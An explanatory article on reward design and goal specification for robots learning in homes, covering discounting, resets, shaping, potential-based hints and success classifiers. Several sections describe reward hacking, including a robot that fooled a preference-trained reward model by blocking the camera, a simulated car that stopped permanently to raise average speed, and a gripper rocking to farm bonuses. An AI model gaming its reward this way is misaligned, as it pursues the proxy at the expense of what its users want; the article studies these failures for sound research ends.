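# Reward Design and Goal Specification for Robots That Learn Outside the Laboratory

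## What does a laboratory supply that a home or workplace does not?

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a system improves by trial and error. The system acts, receives a number that scores the result, and adjusts its behaviour so that later attempts score higher. Roboticists have used it to teach machines to walk, open doors and pick up unfamiliar objects. It is attractive because nobody has to program the movements, but someone still has to supply the score. A household task such as opening a kitchen drawer has no built-in score like a video game's. Reward design is the work of producing that score for a robot. Goal specification is the wider task of conveying what people want the robot to achieve.

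### One arm and one drawer

A robot arm faces a closed drawer, with a camera mounted above and behind it. The *state* is everything about the arm and its surroundings that matters to the task, including the joint angles, how far the drawer is open, and whether a spoon has jammed it. The robot can seldom sense all of this directly, so it must infer the rest from its *observations*, such as camera images and readings from its own joints. Several times a second it takes an *action*, such as moving the gripper two centimetres to the left or closing it. The *policy* is the learned mapping from what the robot senses to what it does. The *reward function* is a rule that assigns a number to what the robot did. For the drawer, the simplest rule gives 1 when the drawer reaches 20 centimetres open and 0 at every other moment. Ibarz, Tan and colleagues (2020) set out most of this vocabulary in *How to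 Train Your Robot with Deep Reinforcement Learning*, a review of their own experiments.

Learning seeks a high total of reward over time, which researchers call the *return*. They usually discount it, so that later rewards count for less:

G = r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + γ³r₃ + …

Here r₀, r₁ and so on are the rewards at successive steps, and γ (gamma) is a number between 0 and 1. With γ at 0.99, opening a drawer at step 20 gives a return of about 0.82, and opening it at step 100 gives about 0.37, so discounting favours the quicker policy. Because the world is partly unpredictable, the learner aims for the highest *expected* return, an average over the ways an attempt might go.

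A reward that arrives only at the end gives no direct credit to the movements that led to it. The *value function* helps assign that credit by estimating the return the robot can expect from a given situation onwards. A robot whose gripper is already around the drawer handle has received no reward yet, but its situation has a high value. After each step, the learner moves its estimate for the previous situation towards the reward just received plus γ times the estimated value of the new situation. Over many attempts, high value estimates spread backwards from the open drawer to the pull, then to the grasp, then to the reach.

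An *episode* is one attempt at a task, from a starting scene to success, failure or a time limit. Before the next episode, someone or something has to *reset* the scene, for example by closing a drawer and moving the arm back to where it started.

*QT-Opt* (Kalashnikov, Irpan and colleagues, 2018) gives a full-scale example from grasping. The robots received one camera's view of a bin, the gripper's height and whether the gripper was open. They could move, turn, open or close the gripper, or end the attempt, which lasted at most 20 steps. The reward was 1 if the gripper held an object above a set height at the end, and 0 otherwise, with 0.05 deducted for each earlier step to encourage speed. In a comparison using camera images alone, that deduction raised grasp success from 53% to 63%. After about 580,000 attempts and another 28,000 for fine-tuning, the full system succeeded in 96% of its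 attempts to grasp objects absent from its training.

Robots that learn outside the laboratory now rely heavily on two newer kinds of network. A *vision-language model* (VLM) learns from images and text and can answer questions about images, such as whether a drawer is open, so it can be used to judge a robot's behaviour. A *vision-language-action model* (VLA) is a robot policy built on a VLM that takes images and an instruction such as "open the drawer" and outputs movements. *Robometer* (2026) turns a VLM into a *reward model*, a trained network that scores a robot's behaviour, using a million recordings that include failed attempts. *Find Something You Can't Do* (2026) uses VLMs to run a VLA's practice.

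### Three missing ingredients

The mathematics above assumes that the state, the reward and a reset after each attempt are given. In *The Ingredients of Real-World Robotic Reinforcement Learning*, Zhu, Yu and colleagues (2020) observed that most successful experiments on real robots had met these assumptions with equipment built into the room. They argued that to learn without this equipment, a robot would need to work from its own raw sensors, assign its own rewards and keep learning when nobody resets the scene. The same team's plain-language account, *The ingredients of real world robotic reinforcement learning* (Gupta, Zhu and colleagues, 2020), contrasts the laboratory with a home, which has no tracking system, no reward signal and no mechanism for resetting the scene.

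The three gaps make one another worse. Zhu and colleagues tested this in simulation with a three-fingered hand that moved an object to a target position. With resets, exact object positions and a hand-written reward, a standard algorithm needed about 200,000 samples to reach a set level of performance. Removing the resets raised that to 500,000. Keeping the resets but learning the reward from pictures of success raised it to 700,000, and making both changes raised it to a million. When the algorithm had to use camera images without resets, it never reached that level with either reward.

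Even the policies that succeeded without resets did badly when the researchers tested them from new starting positions, probably because the object had spent most of training at the goal. Resets prevent this. They also show the learner which situations it will have to handle later.

The equipment a laboratory installs depends closely on the task. In *Path Integral Guided Policy Search*, Chebotar, Kalakrishnan and colleagues (2016) taught a robot arm to open a door, the published task most similar to the drawer. They fixed an inertial sensor, which registers motion and tilt, to the door handle. A person then guided the arm through the opening motion, and attempts scored better the closer their sensor readings came to those from this demonstration. The sensor gave no useful signal until the handle moved, so the team added enough random motion for the arm to touch the handle in at least a tenth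 of attempts. The final policy opened the door in 93.3% of 30 test positions.

In *Collective Robot Reinforcement Learning with Distributed Asynchronous Guided Policy Search* (2016), several robots pooled their experience, each working on its own door. The robots could share a policy, but every door needed its own inertial sensor on the back of the handle to produce the reward.

*Learning to Walk via Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Haarnoja, Ha and colleagues, 2018) used motion capture, which tracks a body's position from outside, to measure how far a small four-legged robot moved forward at each step. The reward increased with distance and decreased when the robot's joints jerked, its body tilted or its front legs folded underneath it. The robot learned to walk in about 400 attempts over two hours. Its policy ran on the robot's own motor angles and body tilt, without the motion-capture data,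 so the trained robot could walk outside the laboratory. It could not continue learning there by the same method, because computing the reward required motion capture. The same was true of the door-opening arm, which acted on camera images and needed the handle sensor only to compute its reward.

Grasping in a bin allowed a simpler test of success. In the experiments of Kalashnikov and colleagues, the arm moved out of view after each attempt and the camera took a picture. The gripper then opened over the bin and the camera took another. If the two pictures differed by more than a threshold, the system concluded that an object had fallen and counted the grasp as a success. Ibarz and colleagues add that the system used the gripper's encoders, which measure how far its fingers have closed. Of 28 apparent failures by the best policy, 3 were successful grasps that the comparison had missed, and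 it was probably least reliable with small objects. The policy still learned well. Dropping the object also reset the scene, because the bin's walls kept everything within reach. Few household tasks are this convenient; letting go of a drawer, for example, does not close it or show whether it was open.

Where no such trick exists, people do the resetting. Haarnoja and colleagues had to retrieve their robot whenever it fell or ran out of floor space, and they listed this dependence on people among the most critical remaining problems. Ibarz and colleagues report that, both in that work and in work on a robot that learned to shoot a hockey puck, the researchers stopped when their backs began to hurt, with fewer than 1,000 attempts recorded in each case.

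Even with cheap cameras, it is still hard to detect whether a robot has completed its task. *Practice Is Not Free* (Telrandhe and Sharma, 2026) describes a low-cost arm that moves a cube between a table and a tray. It uses a camera program as its *success detector*, which reports only whether the task was completed. Even with one cube, one tray and a fixed camera, the program needed three corrections before it was reliable. Because of perspective, the centre of a cube in the tray appeared outside the tray's outline, so the program had to use the point where the cube touched the surface. A cube passing through the air could look as if it had landed, so the program had to wait for it to stay still for 15 frames. The arm also hid the tray at the moment of release, so the program needed an extra rule based on the arm's angle and the cube's absence from the table.

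The 2020 diagnosis still describes the field in late 2026. *What Does It Take For A Generalist Robot Policy To Adapt* (2026) reports that its trial-and-error stage is manageable in simulation, but that failures, resets and safety limit how much a robot can practice on hardware without an operator. *Robots Need More than VLA and World Models* (2026) identifies a related bottleneck. Videos and other broad records of physical activity are plentiful, but they help a robot only after someone has turned them into actions, contacts, goals and rewards that it can use.

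### Learning without episodes

*Autonomous Reinforcement Learning* (Sharma, Xu and colleagues, 2021) formalizes the problem. In the ordinary setting, the world returns to a starting state before every episode. In the paper's setting, a starting state is drawn at random once, and states and actions then continue indefinitely without a reset. At each step, the learning algorithm uses everything that has happened so far to produce the next action and its current best guess at a good policy. The action can differ from the one that policy would choose. For example, a robot learning to close a door must sometimes open it, although the finished policy should never do so.

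The separation leads to two measures of success. *Deployed policy evaluation* concerns the policy that comes out of the practice. Write J(π) for the expected return of a policy π when it starts from an ordinary starting state, π* for the best possible policy and πₜ for the algorithm's guess at time t. The measure adds up the shortfall over training:

D = Σₜ [J(π*) − J(πₜ)]

A low D means that the algorithm found a good policy quickly. How the robot behaved while practising does not enter into it. *Continuing policy evaluation* concerns exactly that behaviour. It is the average reward per step over the robot's whole life:

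C = lim (1/h) · E[r₀ + r₁ + … + r_h], as h grows without bound

For a cleaning robot, the first measure is how well it can clean a messy home after training, and the second is how clean the home stays while it learns.

An algorithm can collect substantial reward over its lifetime and still produce a final policy that fails. In a simulated door-closing task, Sharma and colleagues ran a standard learner with resets only at very long intervals. Its final policy scored 0 out of 1 when the test began with an open door. Yet its average lifetime reward was 0.37 per step, about the same as the 0.33 for a method that also practised undoing the task and whose final policy scored a perfect 1. A learner keeps receiving reward while the door stays shut, so it can collect reward without practising anything.

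Typical experiments reset the scene every 100 to 1,000 steps, which is every few seconds or minutes. Sharma and colleagues suggest that one intervention every few hours or days might be practical, which means 100,000 to 1,000,000 steps between resets. Their framework still needs a reward function, which both of its evaluation metrics, D and C, take as given. Sharma and colleagues acknowledge that this function implicitly requires human engineering.

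### The arithmetic of supervision

Suppose a person needs 2 seconds to judge whether an attempt opened the drawer and 10 seconds to close it and tidy up, both generous guesses. The first row of the table below uses the number of attempts from the walking experiment, and the last row uses the number from the grasping experiment.

| Attempts | Judging | Resetting | Total human time |
|---|---|---|---|
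| 400 | 13 minutes | 67 minutes | 80 minutes |
| 10,000 | 5.6 hours | 28 hours | 33 hours |
| 580,000 | 322 hours | 1,611 hours | 1,933 hours |

The top row represents a tiring morning of work, while the bottom row represents 48 forty-hour weeks for one skill. If 100 robots in 100 homes each learned 20 tasks, with 1,000 attempts per task, they would make two million attempts and require about 6,700 hours of human time. That is more than three years of work for one full-time worker. If machines did every reset, judging the attempts would still take about 1,100 hours.

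The person must also be present at the right moments. Telrandhe and Sharma cap an attempt at about 48 seconds. With 12 seconds of human work after each attempt, one attendant could keep at most five robots busy, and only if the robots were in the same room and never needed help at the same time. Ibarz and colleagues report that most robot-learning experiments had one operator watching one robot, and that the grasping project reached seven robots per operator by designing the task around the bin. Liu et al. (2026), in *One Demonstration Is Enough for Real-World Robotic Reinforcement Learning*, call the need for constant watching a "human bottleneck" because fatigue and cost limit how long training can run.

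Supplying a reward involves two jobs, which these sums count as one: conveying the goal to the robot and checking thousands of attempts against it. In the door experiment, a person conveyed the goal by guiding the arm through the motion, and a sensor on the handle then checked the robot's attempts, 50 in each round. The work of conveying goals grows with the number of tasks, while the work of checking grows with the number of attempts. The 2020 system of Zhu and colleagues divided the jobs in a similar way, with a person supplying pictures of success before training and a learned classifier scoring the practice.

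The two jobs also go wrong in different ways. A sensor might measure the drawer's position to the millimetre, but if the goal covered only distance, a robot would still get full reward for wrenching the drawer off its runners. The picture comparison was a faulty check on a correct goal, since three of the 28 attempts it marked as failures were good grasps.

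## Why is it hard to write down what a robot should do?

A person who hears "open the drawer" knows that the drawer should stay on its runners and that the glasses inside should not break, but a learning robot has only its reward function. The *specification problem* is the difficulty of stating an objective that will produce what people want when the robot pursues it. Researchers call the reward they train with a *proxy reward* to distinguish it from the goal it stands for. With the drawer, the robot may be unable to measure success, the reward may leave out things that people care about, and it may come too rarely for trial and error to find it. Somebody also has to specify the reward again for every task and every home.

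### Measuring success

In a home with no sensor on the drawer, a program has to use camera images to estimate how far the drawer is open, perhaps by measuring the gap between the drawer front and the cabinet. The robot's arm can cover the gap, and a shadow can look like one. Occasional random errors mostly slow learning, but the robot also repeats whatever scores well, even when the score is wrong. If holding its forearm in front of the cabinet makes the program report an open drawer, the robot will learn to hold its forearm there.

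In 2017, Amodei, Christiano and Ray described a robot at OpenAI that fooled a reward model trained on human preferences. According to *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking* (Skalse, Howe and colleagues, 2022), the robot was supposed to grasp an object, but it placed itself between the camera and the object in a way that deceived the model.

Ibarz and colleagues point out that learning from camera images is appealing partly because nobody has to program the robot's vision, but computing the reward from those images can require a hand-built vision system.

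Some outcomes hardly show in images. *A Bird's-Eye View of Iterative Reward Design* (2026) compares automatic reward-design methods. Two members of its research team watched videos of simulated robots and rated how fully each one had completed its task. Their ratings agreed well with the benchmark's own scores on tabletop tasks such as pressing a button (a correlation of 0.78, where 1 is perfect agreement), but much less on assistive tasks such as bathing a patient (0.36) and tasks for humanoid robots (0.26). Success on the assistive and humanoid tasks depended on contact force or forward speed, which people judge poorly by eye. Two raters are too few to establish the exact figures, but force is also hard to judge from a camera in a kitchen.

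### What the reward leaves out

Even with perfect measurement, the drawer rule counts only distance, and discounting means a violent jerk earns a higher return than a slow pull. With a discount factor of γ = 0.99, a drawer that flies open at step 10 gives a return of 0.90, while one that opens gently at step 20 gives 0.82. The rule doesn't account for the glasses inside or a child standing beside the drawer.

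*Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (Amodei and colleagues, 2016) discusses side effects like these. *Reward (Mis)design for Autonomous Driving* (Knox, Allievi and colleagues, 2021) takes up its point that leaving an attribute out of the reward "implicitly expresses indifference" to it. If a driving reward counts progress but not comfort, the car has no reason to brake gently. Amodei and colleagues suggested penalising a robot's overall impact on its surroundings when a designer cannot list everything that matters. Knox and colleagues warn that such a penalty can itself distort the goal. For example, it would count an open drawer as an impact even if the robot's task was to open it.

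After adding the missing attributes, the designer must weigh them against one another. Suppose that opening the drawer earns 1, doing nothing earns 0 and breaking the drawer earns −c. A robot that succeeds with probability p, and otherwise breaks the drawer, has an expected reward of p − (1 − p)c. With c = 1, trying is better than doing nothing whenever the robot succeeds more than half the time. Few people would guess that an owner who would accept only one broken drawer in 1,000 attempts needs c = 999.

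Knox and colleagues applied this reasoning to driving. They reviewed 19 papers on reinforcement learning for autonomous cars and studied 10 of them closely, mostly by writing to the researchers for missing details. For nine of those ten, they could calculate the total reward for staying parked and for driving well until crashing halfway to the destination. Seven of the nine reward functions gave a higher total to the trip that ended in a crash.

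The team then asked how many kilometres per collision a car would have to average under each reward function before driving scored better than staying parked. In all nine cases, the threshold was no safer than the team's rough estimate for a drunk American driver aged 16 or 17. Even under the strictest function, a car that crashed 2,000 times as often as that teenager would have scored better by driving than by staying parked. One of the nine came from work on a racing game, where real safety standards do not apply.

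A reasonable argument for mild penalties is that a beginner penalised heavily for every collision may learn never to move. Knox and colleagues reply that the designer can fix the true penalty in advance, train with a smaller one at first and raise it as the driving improves.

Their survey describes practice up to 2021, but its test is still useful because people who cannot score a behaviour numerically can often say which of two behaviours is better. *Towards Improving Reward Design in RL* (2025) turns the idea into a metric for how closely a reward function's ranking of behaviours matches a person's, so the metric's reliability depends on how reliable the person's stated preferences are.

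Some current benchmarks also use rewards that omit important requirements. *A Bird's-Eye View of Iterative Reward Design* describes a simulated robot that scratches a patient's itch. One policy scored well on the benchmark's hand-written reward even though it once pressed on the patient's arm with more than 3 kilonewtons, roughly the weight of 300 kilograms.

### Easy to state, hard to learn

The drawer rule is a *sparse reward*, which is zero except at rare moments such as success. Until the drawer happens to open, every attempt gets a reward of 0, so the reward doesn't distinguish a near miss from a wild swing. Suppose random movements bring the gripper to the handle in one attempt out of 10, close it around the handle in one out of 50 of those, and then pull the right way in one out of 20 of those. The robot would succeed once in 10,000 attempts, or about once every 83 hours at 30 seconds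 per attempt.

A *dense reward* gives the robot a graded score at most steps, based for example on how close its gripper is to the handle. *Reward shaping* means adding such scores to the true reward to guide learning.

Experiments from 2017 showed how much learning then depended on rewards for partial progress. In *Data-efficient Deep Reinforcement Learning for Dexterous Manipulation*, Popov and colleagues (2017) trained a simulated arm to pick up one Lego brick and stack it on another. When the only reward was 1 for a finished stack, the arm learned nothing. The team then added 0.25 for lifting the brick at least 3 centimetres, and the arm slowly learned to grasp. When they also rewarded it for approaching the brick, it learned to grasp sooner but still did not stack. It learned the whole task only when the reward also rose smoothly as the held brick neared the other one. *Learning Complex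 Dexterous Manipulation with Deep Reinforcement Learning and Demonstrations* (2017) reports a similar pattern for a simulated hand, with sparse rewards failing on most tasks and shaped rewards working.

The hints also caused problems. In one version, Popov and colleagues' arm learned a grip unsuitable for stacking. In another, it held on to the brick because letting go would have ended the grasping reward before the stacking reward arrived. In a third, the program calculated the grasping reward from the wrong point on the brick, and the arm earned that reward by flipping the brick over.

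Popov and colleagues also trained the arm without hints by starting each attempt at a random point along a successful run by an earlier controller. The arm often began close to the goal, so it could learn from the sparse reward alone. The trained stacking policy succeeded from 95.5% of 1,000 random starts. However, the method requires a person or controller that can already do much of the task, and the scene must be reset differently for each attempt.

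Hints can also keep a robot from making a necessary movement. Ibarz and colleagues describe a gripper that reaches a door handle at an angle from which it cannot turn the handle. It has to back away and try another approach, but a strong reward for closeness discourages backing away, so the robot may never discover the solution.

A carelessly written hint can even lead a robot to ignore the goal. Suppose the designer adds 0.1 for every step that brings the gripper 2 centimetres closer to the drawer handle, and deducts nothing for moving away. The gripper starts 20 centimetres from the handle, and an attempt lasts at most 200 steps. A robot that goes straight to the handle and opens the drawer at step 20 collects about 0.96 in approach bonuses and 0.82 for the drawer, for a return of roughly 1.8. A robot that rocks forwards and backwards never opens the drawer, but it collects a bonus on every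 second step, for a return of about 4.4, more than twice as much.

Randløv and Alstrøm (1998) describe an early case of this problem in *Learning to Drive a Bicycle Using Reinforcement Learning and Shaping*. They rewarded a simulated cyclist for riding towards a goal but did not penalise it for riding away, so it rode around its starting point in circles with a radius of 20 to 50 metres.

### Hints that leave the goal alone

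Ng, Harada and Russell (1999), in *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations*, traced well-known failures of this sort to the form of the hint and proposed a form that avoids them. The designer chooses a *potential* Φ (phi), a function that assigns a number to every state, and adds this to the reward at each step:

F = γΦ(s′) − Φ(s)

Here s is the state before the step and s′ is the state after it. Moving to a state with a higher potential earns a bonus, and moving back costs about as much. The total of these hints over an attempt, discounted like any other reward, is

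[γΦ(s₁) − Φ(s₀)] + γ[γΦ(s₂) − Φ(s₁)] + γ²[γΦ(s₃) − Φ(s₂)] + … = −Φ(s₀)

The potential of s₁ appears once with a plus sign and once with a minus sign, as does the potential of every later state, so these terms cancel. If the designer sets the potential to zero once an attempt has ended, only the starting potential is left. The robot cannot change where it started, so the hints shift the expected return of every policy by the same amount, which leaves the best policy unchanged.

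For the drawer, let Φ rise evenly from 0 at a distance of 20 centimetres to 1 at the handle. A step from 20 to 18 centimetres earns 0.99 × 0.1 − 0 = 0.099. The step back earns 0.99 × 0 − 0.1 = −0.1, which is worth −0.099 after one step's discount, so rocking back and forth now earns nothing overall. Opening the drawer at step 20 earns 0.82, as it did without hints. A gripper that needs to back away from the handle loses some reward but regains it on the next approach.

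In lecture slides on *Policy invariance under reward transformations*, Klassen (2016) gives the proof in terms of individual actions. Potential-based hints lower the long-run value of every action in a state by the same amount, the state's potential Φ(s). The order of the actions therefore does not change, and nearly optimal policies remain nearly optimal. Klassen also explains that the best potential is the value function of the best policy. A designer who knew that function would already have solved the task, so in practice the potential is an estimate.

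Wiewiora, in *Potential-Based Shaping and Q-Value Initialization are Equivalent*, proved that a learner with such hints makes the same updates as one without them that starts from suitably adjusted value estimates, so the hints give the learner a head start without changing its goal. *Invariance in Policy Optimisation* (2022) later identified the full set of reward changes that preserve the best policies.

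The guarantee has helped robots less than one might expect. *Benchmarking Potential Based Rewards* (2023) tested potential-based shaping on a humanoid robot and found only marginal gains in learning speed over ordinary shaping, though the results depended much less on the size of the bonuses. Computing the potential also requires measurements, such as the distance from gripper to handle, that may not be available in a home. Finally, the theorem guarantees only that the hints preserve the best policy for the designer's original reward, so if that reward doesn't account for the glasses in the drawer, the best policy with hints won't either.

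Many designers have not used the guarantee. Knox and colleagues reviewed 19 driving papers and judged that 13 contained shaping, such as rewards for staying near the centre of the lane or penalties for changing lanes. They examined eight of those 13 closely, and none separated the shaping from the true reward or discussed whether the shaping was safe.

In October 2026, *A Bird's-Eye View of Iterative Reward Design* still described a central difficulty of the field as the choice between a reward that a robot can learn from and one that faithfully represents the task. Rewards written by software can fail in either way. *Causal Reward World Models* (2026) examined rewards that Eureka, a system built on a language model, wrote for 20 simulated manipulation tasks. About 21% of the rewards gave the learner no useful signal, and about 10% let it score highly while failing the task.

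### When a proxy parts from its goal

*Reward hacking* means gaining proxy reward in ways that do not serve, or that harm, the intended goal. The rocking gripper and the flipped brick are both examples. Skalse and colleagues gave the idea its first formal definition. A proxy and a true reward are *hackable* if there are two policies, π and π′, whose expected returns J compare as follows:

J_proxy(π) < J_proxy(π′) and J_true(π) > J_true(π′)

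Switching from π to π′ then raises the proxy return but lowers the true return. If no such pair exists, the proxy is *unhackable*.

One example is a robot that can clean an attic, a bedroom and a kitchen, each worth 1 to the owner. Suppose its proxy reward counts the attic and the bedroom but ignores the kitchen. That proxy is unhackable, because switching from one set of rooms to another never raises the proxy score while lowering the value to the owner. A proxy that counts only the attic is hackable, because cleaning the attic alone scores 1 and cleaning the other two rooms scores 0, although those two rooms are worth 2 to the owner.

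Ignoring differences in importance can also be harmless or harmful. If the rooms are worth 1, 1.5 and 2 to the owner, a proxy that counts each as 1 is unhackable. If the kitchen is worth 3 instead, the proxy fails because it ranks the attic and bedroom together above the kitchen alone, even though they are worth only 2.5 to the owner. Roughly, an omission is safe when everything left out matters less in total than any single thing left in. The drawer rule fails that test badly because a broken drawer matters more than an open one.

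These examples allow only a handful of policies. Skalse and colleagues proved that over all policies, including those that choose actions partly by chance, a proxy is unhackable only in two uninteresting cases, when the proxy or the true reward gives every policy the same return, or when both rank all policies identically.

A simple version of the argument mixes two policies. Suppose the proxy and the true reward never conflict, so they share a best and a worst policy. A robot can flip a weighted coin at the start to choose between these two, and changing the weight lets it reach any return between the two extremes. For any third policy, one weight matches its true return and one matches its proxy return. If these weights differ, a weight between them gives a higher return than the third policy on one reward and a lower return on the other, which is a conflict. The two weights must therefore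 always be equal, which means both rewards rank all policies in the same order. The result still holds when we consider only policies with nearly the best proxy return. It does not hold for a finite list of policies, because any such list with real differences in behaviour has some useful unhackable proxy.

The theorem shows that a harmful exchange exists, but not that a learner will find it. Skalse and colleagues call their definition arguably too strict, because it also counts cases where a policy with a poor proxy score happens to do great good. They add that careful practitioners had usually been able to avoid reward hacking until then.

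Pan, Bhatia and Steinhardt (2022), in *The Effects of Reward Misspecification*, studied when learners increase a proxy reward at the expense of the true reward. They wrote nine flawed proxy rewards for four simulations of road traffic, pandemic policy, insulin dosing and an Atari game. Some proxies gave the right considerations the wrong weights, some replaced one measure with another, and one measured only part of the area that mattered. They then varied the learners' capability, mainly by changing the size of their neural networks by a factor of 100 to 10,000. With five of the nine proxies, the true reward fell as the proxy reward rose, and in four of those cases behaviour changed suddenly at some level of capability.

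In one traffic simulation, the goal was a short average commute, but the reward was based on average speed. Smaller neural networks let a car merge from the slip road, which slowed the other traffic slightly. Larger ones stopped the car on the slip road permanently. Average speed rose because the many cars on the highway no longer had to brake, but the people in the stopped car never arrived.

Pan and colleagues designed their proxies to be flawed, so five out of nine is not an estimate of how often ordinary rewards fail. Greater capability did not always do harm. In the Atari game, a proxy that rewarded staying alive without shooting led most of the larger networks to fly more skilfully and earn more points. Still, a proxy that worked with a weak learner may fail with a better one, which is a risk for a robot meant to improve over months of practice in a home.

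*A Bird's-Eye View of Iterative Reward Design* gives recent evidence from simulated robots. The researchers scored 67 learned policies using the hand-written rewards for walking and crawling in HumanoidBench, a set of tasks for humanoid robots. Nine policies earned more than 75% of the available reward, but the raters judged all nine unnatural. To check that the reward was at fault rather than some quirk of learning, the researchers programmed two movements by hand, hopping while facing backwards and rocking in place, and both earned comparable scores.

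### Can one number express every task?

The rewards described so far are *Markov*, meaning that each reward depends only on the current state, the action and the next state. *On the Expressivity of Markov Reward* (Abel, Dabney and colleagues, 2021) examines which tasks such rewards can express. It defines a task in three ways: as a set of acceptable behaviours, as a ranking of behaviours and as a ranking of individual histories. Markov rewards can express many tasks of each type, but the paper proves that each type also includes tasks they cannot express.

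*On the Limitations of Markovian Rewards* (2024) gives the example "always go in the same direction". For instance, a robot polishing a kitchen drawer front might be allowed to stroke from left to right or from right to left, as long as it never switches. Any Markov reward that makes both consistent policies optimal makes both directions equally good at every point on the drawer front, so a robot that switches at random earns just as much.

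The usual solution is to add the relevant history to the robot's state. If the state includes the direction of the robot's first stroke, a Markov reward can penalise a later change of direction. A *reward machine* does this systematically by keeping a small memory of what has already happened. *On The Expressivity of Objective-Specification Formalisms in Reinforcement Learning* (2023) proves that reward machines can express a ranking of policies that ordinary Markov rewards cannot. Other formal languages also have limits. Linear temporal logic can state conditions such as "eventually" and "never", but when the policy and environment are both deterministic, it can only separate policies that satisfy a formula from those that don't.

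For household tasks, this limit is less serious than the other difficulties. Skalse and colleagues note that for any single desired behaviour, there is a reward function that makes it optimal, so an adequate reward for the drawer task exists in principle, though people still have to find it.

### Every task in every home

Popov and colleagues needed five reward terms, each with its own scale, to teach one arm to stack one pair of bricks. Ibarz and colleagues found such rewards hard to extend to many manipulation tasks, even in simulation, because the number of situations a designer must cover can grow exponentially. Homes also differ in their furniture and in what their owners want. Knox and colleagues likewise note that, for cars, the priorities of passengers, pedestrians and regulators vary by region, so ideal design might require many reward functions.

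Designers have mostly relied on trial and error. They write a reward, train a policy, look at the result and adjust the reward. All eight groups that described their process to Knox and colleagues worked this way. In *The Perils of Trial-and-Error Reward Design*, Booth, Knox and colleagues (2023) found that 92% of the 24 practitioners they surveyed did too, and then tested the effects of designing rewards this way.

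Booth and colleagues tested reward functions on a small grid with food in one corner and water in another. A simulated creature had 200 steps and scored a point for every step on which it was not hungry, but it could eat only when it was not thirsty. Each reward function assigned a number to each of the four combinations of hungry or not and thirsty or not. The researchers trained learners with 5,196 such functions and ranked the functions by the learners' scores. They then changed one setting of the learning algorithm and ranked the functions again. On a scale where 1 means identical rankings and 0 means no relation, the agreement was between 0.04 and 0.12. One function led to average scores of at most about 20,000 with a discount factor (γ) of 0.99 and at least about 87,000 with a γ of 0.8. A reward tuned for one learner may therefore be nearly useless for another.

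The team also gave 30 people with training in reinforcement learning, mostly graduate students, an hour each to solve the task. The plain score would have worked as a reward, yet 97% added hints. The final reward functions had the intended best policy in 83% of cases when food and water lay in neighbouring corners, but in only 47% when they lay in opposite corners. Of the 22 participants who had tried several functions and chosen one that was valid in the easy layouts, 15 had discarded a function that worked much better with at least one standard algorithm.

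The main cause was a misunderstanding of how rewards add up. Most participants rated each condition by how good it seemed at that moment. One gave 0.3 for being hungry but not thirsty, −1 for being both, −0.35 for being thirsty but not hungry and 1 for being neither. Each number looks sensible on its own, but the best policy under that reward was to keep drinking forever and stay hungry. A creature that does this collects up to 60 points over 200 steps and avoids the risk of getting thirsty on the way to the food.

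Writing a reward for a kitchen is harder than writing one for a small grid, and a kitchen's layout changes more often. In the earlier example of 100 homes with 20 tasks each, a separate reward for every task in every home would mean 2,000 rewards. At an hour each, writing them would take an expert a full working year. If the expert did no better than Booth and colleagues' participants, about half of the rewards would be wrong for at least some arrangements of the room.

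## Can a person show the goal instead of writing it?

A kitchen owner may be unable to write a reward for opening a drawer, but can easily photograph an open drawer. The owner could also guide the robot's arm through the motion, pick the better of two attempts, or push the arm away from a glass. Researchers have developed methods for turning each of these acts into a reward. The methods differ in what the person has to do and in how much of the goal is left undetermined.

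### Pictures of success

A *success classifier* is a network that takes an image and outputs the probability that the task is complete. The simplest way to use one is to train it on pictures of open and closed drawers, freeze it, and reward the robot according to the classifier's output. In *End-to-End Robotic Reinforcement Learning without Reward Engineering*, Singh, Yang and colleagues (2019) tried this with a real arm on three tasks: pushing a mug onto a coaster, draping a cloth over a box and sliding a book into a gap on a shelf. The arm failed all ten test trials of each task.

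A frozen classifier is easy to exploit because its output is reliable only for images similar to those in its training set. A learning robot produces many images unlike those, and the classifier may score some failures, such as the forearm held in front of the cabinet, as successes. To prevent this in advance, the user would need to supply examples of failure from every situation the robot might reach.

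Fu, Singh and colleagues (2018), in *Variational Inverse Control with Events*, take the examples of failure from the robot's own practice instead. Their method, VICE, has four steps:

1. The user supplies examples of the finished task.
2. The robot runs its current policy and stores what it observes.
3. The algorithm trains the classifier to separate the user's examples, labelled as successes, from the robot's experience, all labelled as failures.
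4. The algorithm improves the policy with a reward computed from the classifier, and returns to step 2.

Suppose each round of training uses equal numbers of images from the user and the robot. If one kind of image makes up a share a of the user's pictures and a share b of the robot's, the best possible classifier gives it a success probability of a/(a + b). A robot that has learned the forearm trick might produce images of it 30% of the time. The user's pictures include none, so the score for these images falls to 0 and the trick stops working. Open drawers make up all of the user's pictures and perhaps 1% of the robot's early experience, so they score 0.99. The method mislabels the robot's real successes as failures, but this does little harm, because open drawers still score 1/(1 + 0.5), or 0.67, even when they appear in half of the robot's images.

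In the exact version, the classifier's output D has a fixed form:

D = p / (p + π)

Here p is a score that the network learns for a state and action, and π is the probability that the current policy takes that action in that state. The reward is

log D − log(1 − D) = log p − log π

The first term favours situations that resemble success. The second favours varied actions, which help the robot explore.

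Fu and colleagues compared VICE with a classifier trained once, using random behaviour as its examples of failure. When a simulated arm pushed an object towards a target, the object ended up 0.25 units away on average with the fixed classifier and 0.09 with VICE. With a reward of 1 for true success and 0 otherwise, the distance was 0.17. VICE did better than this because its reward rises gradually as the scene looks more like success. However, this task required 10,000 images of success.

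Singh and colleagues reduced that number to 80 per task by letting the robot ask questions. Every 250 or 500 steps, their system picked the new image that its classifier scored as most likely to show success and asked the user whether it did. Asking about the images the classifier was least certain of worked less well, since a learner exploits only failures that are scored as successes. The user answered 25 questions for the mug, 50 for the cloth and 75 for the book, and practice took between 90 minutes and 4 hours. With the questions and VICE, the arm succeeded in all ten trials of every task. It never got the mug onto the coaster without the questions, and it never shelved the book without VICE.

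Because the pictures showed books in different gaps, the robot could use whichever gap was nearest, which a single target image would not have allowed. But a picture of an open drawer does not show how fast the drawer moved, whether a glass broke on the way, or whether the drawer should be open at some point, at the end or the whole time. Fu and colleagues derive a separate learning rule for each of these last three cases, and the designer must choose one.

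Long tasks cause another problem, which Robohub's *Making RL tractable by learning more informative reward functions* (2021) illustrates with a maze. A classifier soon gives every place the robot has visited a success probability near 0, so the reward doesn't guide the robot toward the goal. If the designer smooths the output so that nearby places score alike, the reward outside the goal is highest just across a wall from it, and the robot gets stuck there.

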